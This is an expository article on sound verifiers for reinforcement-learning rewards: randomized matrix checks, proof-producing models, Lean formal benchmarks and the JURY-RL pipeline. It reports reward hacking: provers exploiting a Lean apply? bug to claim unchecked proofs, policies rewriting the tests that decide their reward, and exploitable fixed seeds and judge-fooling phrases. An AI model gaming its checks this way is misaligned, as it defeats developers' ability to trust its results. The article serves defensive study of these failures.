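If *C* is wrong, *D* = *C* − *AB* has some nonzero entry $d_{ij}$. Entry *i* of *Dr* is $d_{ij}r_j$ plus terms that don't involve $r_j$. Whatever those terms add up to, at most one of the two values of $r_j$ makes the entry zero. Any wrong product therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and *k* independent rounds with probability at most $2^{-k}$.

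With 20 rounds the limit is about one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, those rounds take about 60 million multiply-and-add steps, compared with a billion for ordinary multiplication. If a policy submitted a million wrong products, the verifier would accept fewer than one of them on average. Training would have no repeatable error to reinforce, because an error that passed once would almost certainly fail the next time.

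The guarantee depends on fresh randomness. If developers fixed the random seed so that *r* was always (1, 0), the verifier would never examine the second column, and the policy could learn to fill it with anything. Amit and colleagues likewise note that a proof system is sound only if the prover doesn't know the verifier's questions in advance. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) uses the Fiat–Shamir heuristic to remove the dialogue from such protocols, but their security then depends on the assumption that certain computations are too hard for the prover.

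Running a model judge repeatedly gives no comparable guarantee. Each round of the matrix check has at least an even chance of catching any given error, regardless of earlier rounds, but a phrase that fools a judge once will often fool it again. The 72B judge that Zhao and colleagues tested was still easy to fool with majority voting. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory models the verifier as an algorithm that executes every check exactly, which neither a person nor a language model does.

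### Models that prove their answers

Amit and colleagues trained a model against a verifier with a soundness error of zero. The task was to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, such as 53 for 212 and 159. Along with its answer *y*, the model had to supply two whole numbers, $z_0$ and $z_1$. The verifier accepted if *y* divided both inputs and

$$y = 212\,z_0 + 159\,z_1$$

The correct answer, 53, passes with 1 and −1, since 212 − 159 = 53. The answer 106 satisfies the equation with 2 and −2 but doesn't divide 159. The answer 1 divides both inputs but can't satisfy the equation, because every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. In general, the equation makes *y* a multiple of the greatest common divisor, and the division test prevents it from being larger.

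The model was a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters, and the inputs went up to 10,000. The table shows how often the model gave the right answer and how often the verifier accepted its proof.

| Training | Correct | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | (no proofs) |
| Examples of valid proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

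The reinforcement learning run rewarded the model whenever the verifier accepted. No wrong answer could earn that reward, so the rise from 60.3% to 78.3% had to come from correct answers with valid proofs. The run took more than a month on one GPU. A drawback of soundness is that the verifier also rejects correct answers that lack a valid proof. The table shows that after training on plain examples, the model gave a correct answer but failed to prove it on 38.5% of inputs.

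These two columns are averages over the test inputs and could be lower on other inputs. The soundness guarantee would still hold, so if a model did badly on those inputs, the verifier would reject more of its answers but would not accept any wrong ones.

The approach requires a precise definition of the correct answer and a hand-written verifier that has been proved sound and runs in a trustworthy environment. In the experiments, each task also needs its own model. Interactive proofs exist for a very large class of problems, including every yes-or-no problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. But nobody can write such a verifier for good medical advice, because good medical advice has no formal definition.

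### What a proof checker certifies

Proof assistants such as Lean apply the same idea to much of mathematics. A user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program called the kernel checks whether the proof establishes the theorem. The kernel checks every proof the same way, so the proof can come from any source, including a language model.

Training usually starts from a problem in ordinary language, which someone must translate into a formal statement. The kernel doesn't check the translation. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five widely used collections of Lean problems, containing 10,318 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 findings, and Lean could prove 398 of these to be real defects, such as a false theorem or contradictory assumptions.

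Neither count is an error rate, because several versions contain the same problems, one problem can produce several findings, and most findings are warnings about risky notation that may be harmless. Half of the proven defects are of one type and come from one collection, ProverBench, whose files declare unproved statements as axioms.

Some faults in formal problem statements let a prover succeed without solving the intended problem. One problem concerned an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is *N*. The formal version assumed that no number below *N* was a period, but Lean counts zero as a period of every word, so the assumptions contradicted each other. Because a contradiction implies any conclusion, a prover could pass without doing the mathematics. Another problem, from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad, was formalized as a proof of an inequality, without the question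 of when the two sides are equal.

Other faults make a correct solution impossible. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it rounds a negative result up to zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. In the formal version of one problem, *b*² − 4*b* + 5 therefore equals 5 instead of 2 when *b* = 1, which makes the theorem false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements and tested two provers on them. Neither prover had solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two.

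A misstated theorem can go unnoticed until a system proves it. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, resolved the formal version of problem 124 in a collection of open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. That version was weaker than the question Erdős had meant to ask, but nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

The software around the kernel can also fail. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug in the proof-search command `apply?` could make the system report success for a theorem that the kernel had never checked. At least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's purported proofs depended on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues take this as a sign that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Three proofs don't establish that training had reinforced the behavior, but the bug looked like an exploitable trigger because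 the same command could work on many problems, whereas a misstated theorem helps only on its own problem.

### Translating answers automatically

Some training methods have a model write the formal statements, which makes the translation part of the verifier. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) takes the most common answer in each group of outputs, has it translated into Lean and tries to prove it. If the proof succeeds, the outputs with that answer earn a reward. Gupta and Joshi give the pipeline's precision as 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong even though each came with a proof.

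Chen and colleagues state that their guarantee requires a faithful translation, and they expect imperfect translations mainly to prevent correct answers from being certified. A precision of 84.5% suggests that wrong acceptances are also a considerable problem. But the wrong acceptances did little measurable damage in training. Gupta and Joshi report average scores on nine benchmarks close to those from training on the true answers, for example 35.40 against 35.56. The vote may help, since an unusual wrong answer will rarely be the most common one in its group.

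The proof also covers only part of the reward. When Lean can't confirm the majority answer, a fallback penalizes that answer and rewards others according to how many outputs share them. Suppose four of eight outputs give the unconfirmed majority answer, three agree on a second answer and one gives a third. By the published formula, the three that agree receive a positive reward, although nobody has proved their answer either.

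### Checking every case

If there are few enough possible answers, developers can test all of them. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Suppose the verifier extracts one such number from each output and rejects the output if it can't. For a set of 30 problems, developers can run the comparison on all 30,000 pairs of problem and answer and confirm that it accepts only the reference answer for each problem. Unlike an adversarial search that finds no false positives, this test covers every possible answer.

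A test suite can also be exhaustive. A function that takes two integers from 0 to 255 has only 65,536 possible inputs. If a program's result depends only on these inputs, a suite that tests all of them can't accept a wrong program. The three tests of an MBPP task can't cover every input to a function that accepts lists of any length.

Exhaustive checks require a finite set of inputs, enough computing power to go through them, and a reliable way to decide what is correct for each one. The access-control programs that Arunkumar and colleagues used met these conditions because they had only 124,416 possible requests. Free text doesn't meet them, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token outputs, and nobody could test a model judge on even the short responses.

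### Errors outside the proof

Gupta and Joshi list four places where errors enter training: the reference answers, answer extraction, the checker, and any access that lets the policy change the verifier. A soundness proof for the checker rules out errors only in the checker.

In the AIME example, an exhaustive test of the comparison would still pass if a reference answer were wrong. It would also miss a parser that takes the last number in an output as the answer even when the policy lists several candidates. Developers can extend the proof to the parser, but they must then define which number in an arbitrary text counts as the policy's answer.

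A policy can exploit even a correct checker with a correct specification if it can change the checker or its inputs. In Khalifa and colleagues' puzzle, policies rewrote the test, so a proof about the original test would not have covered the altered one that determined the reward. The divisor protocol would fail in the same way if a policy could replace 212 and 159 with easier numbers. To prevent this, developers have to keep the checker and its inputs where the policy can't write to them.

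For Lean, Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend patched versions, a list of permitted axioms and a ban on `native_decide`, a command that makes the proof depend on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. They also advise against `sorry`, the usual placeholder for a missing proof, because it adds the unproved theorem to the environment as if it were true. A prover could then cite the theorem as its own proof.

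### Is a smaller specification easier to trust?

Even if a proof only moves the problem from the verifier to the specification, that can help a lot. A collection of formal problems contains a fixed number of statements, which people can review before training begins. A policy can write millions of new outputs, but it can't add flaws to statements it can't edit. A corrected statement also stays correct, whereas a judge hardened against one set of phrases may still accept others.

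Formal statements are also easier to test automatically than a judge's written instructions. Lean confirmed the 398 defects in the audit, but no similar procedure can prove that a judge's instructions are flawed. Provers can also help find defects, since a surprisingly short proof of a hard problem is a reason to reread the statement.

The advantage is smaller if people can't check the specification reliably. On 92 problems chosen for the purpose, GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the labelled translation errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct, so experts would have to dismiss about three false alarms for each real error. Reviewers may also have to understand definitions elsewhere in Lean's mathematical library to check a short statement. In a pipeline such as JURY-RL, they can't review all the statements in advance, because a model translates new answers throughout training.
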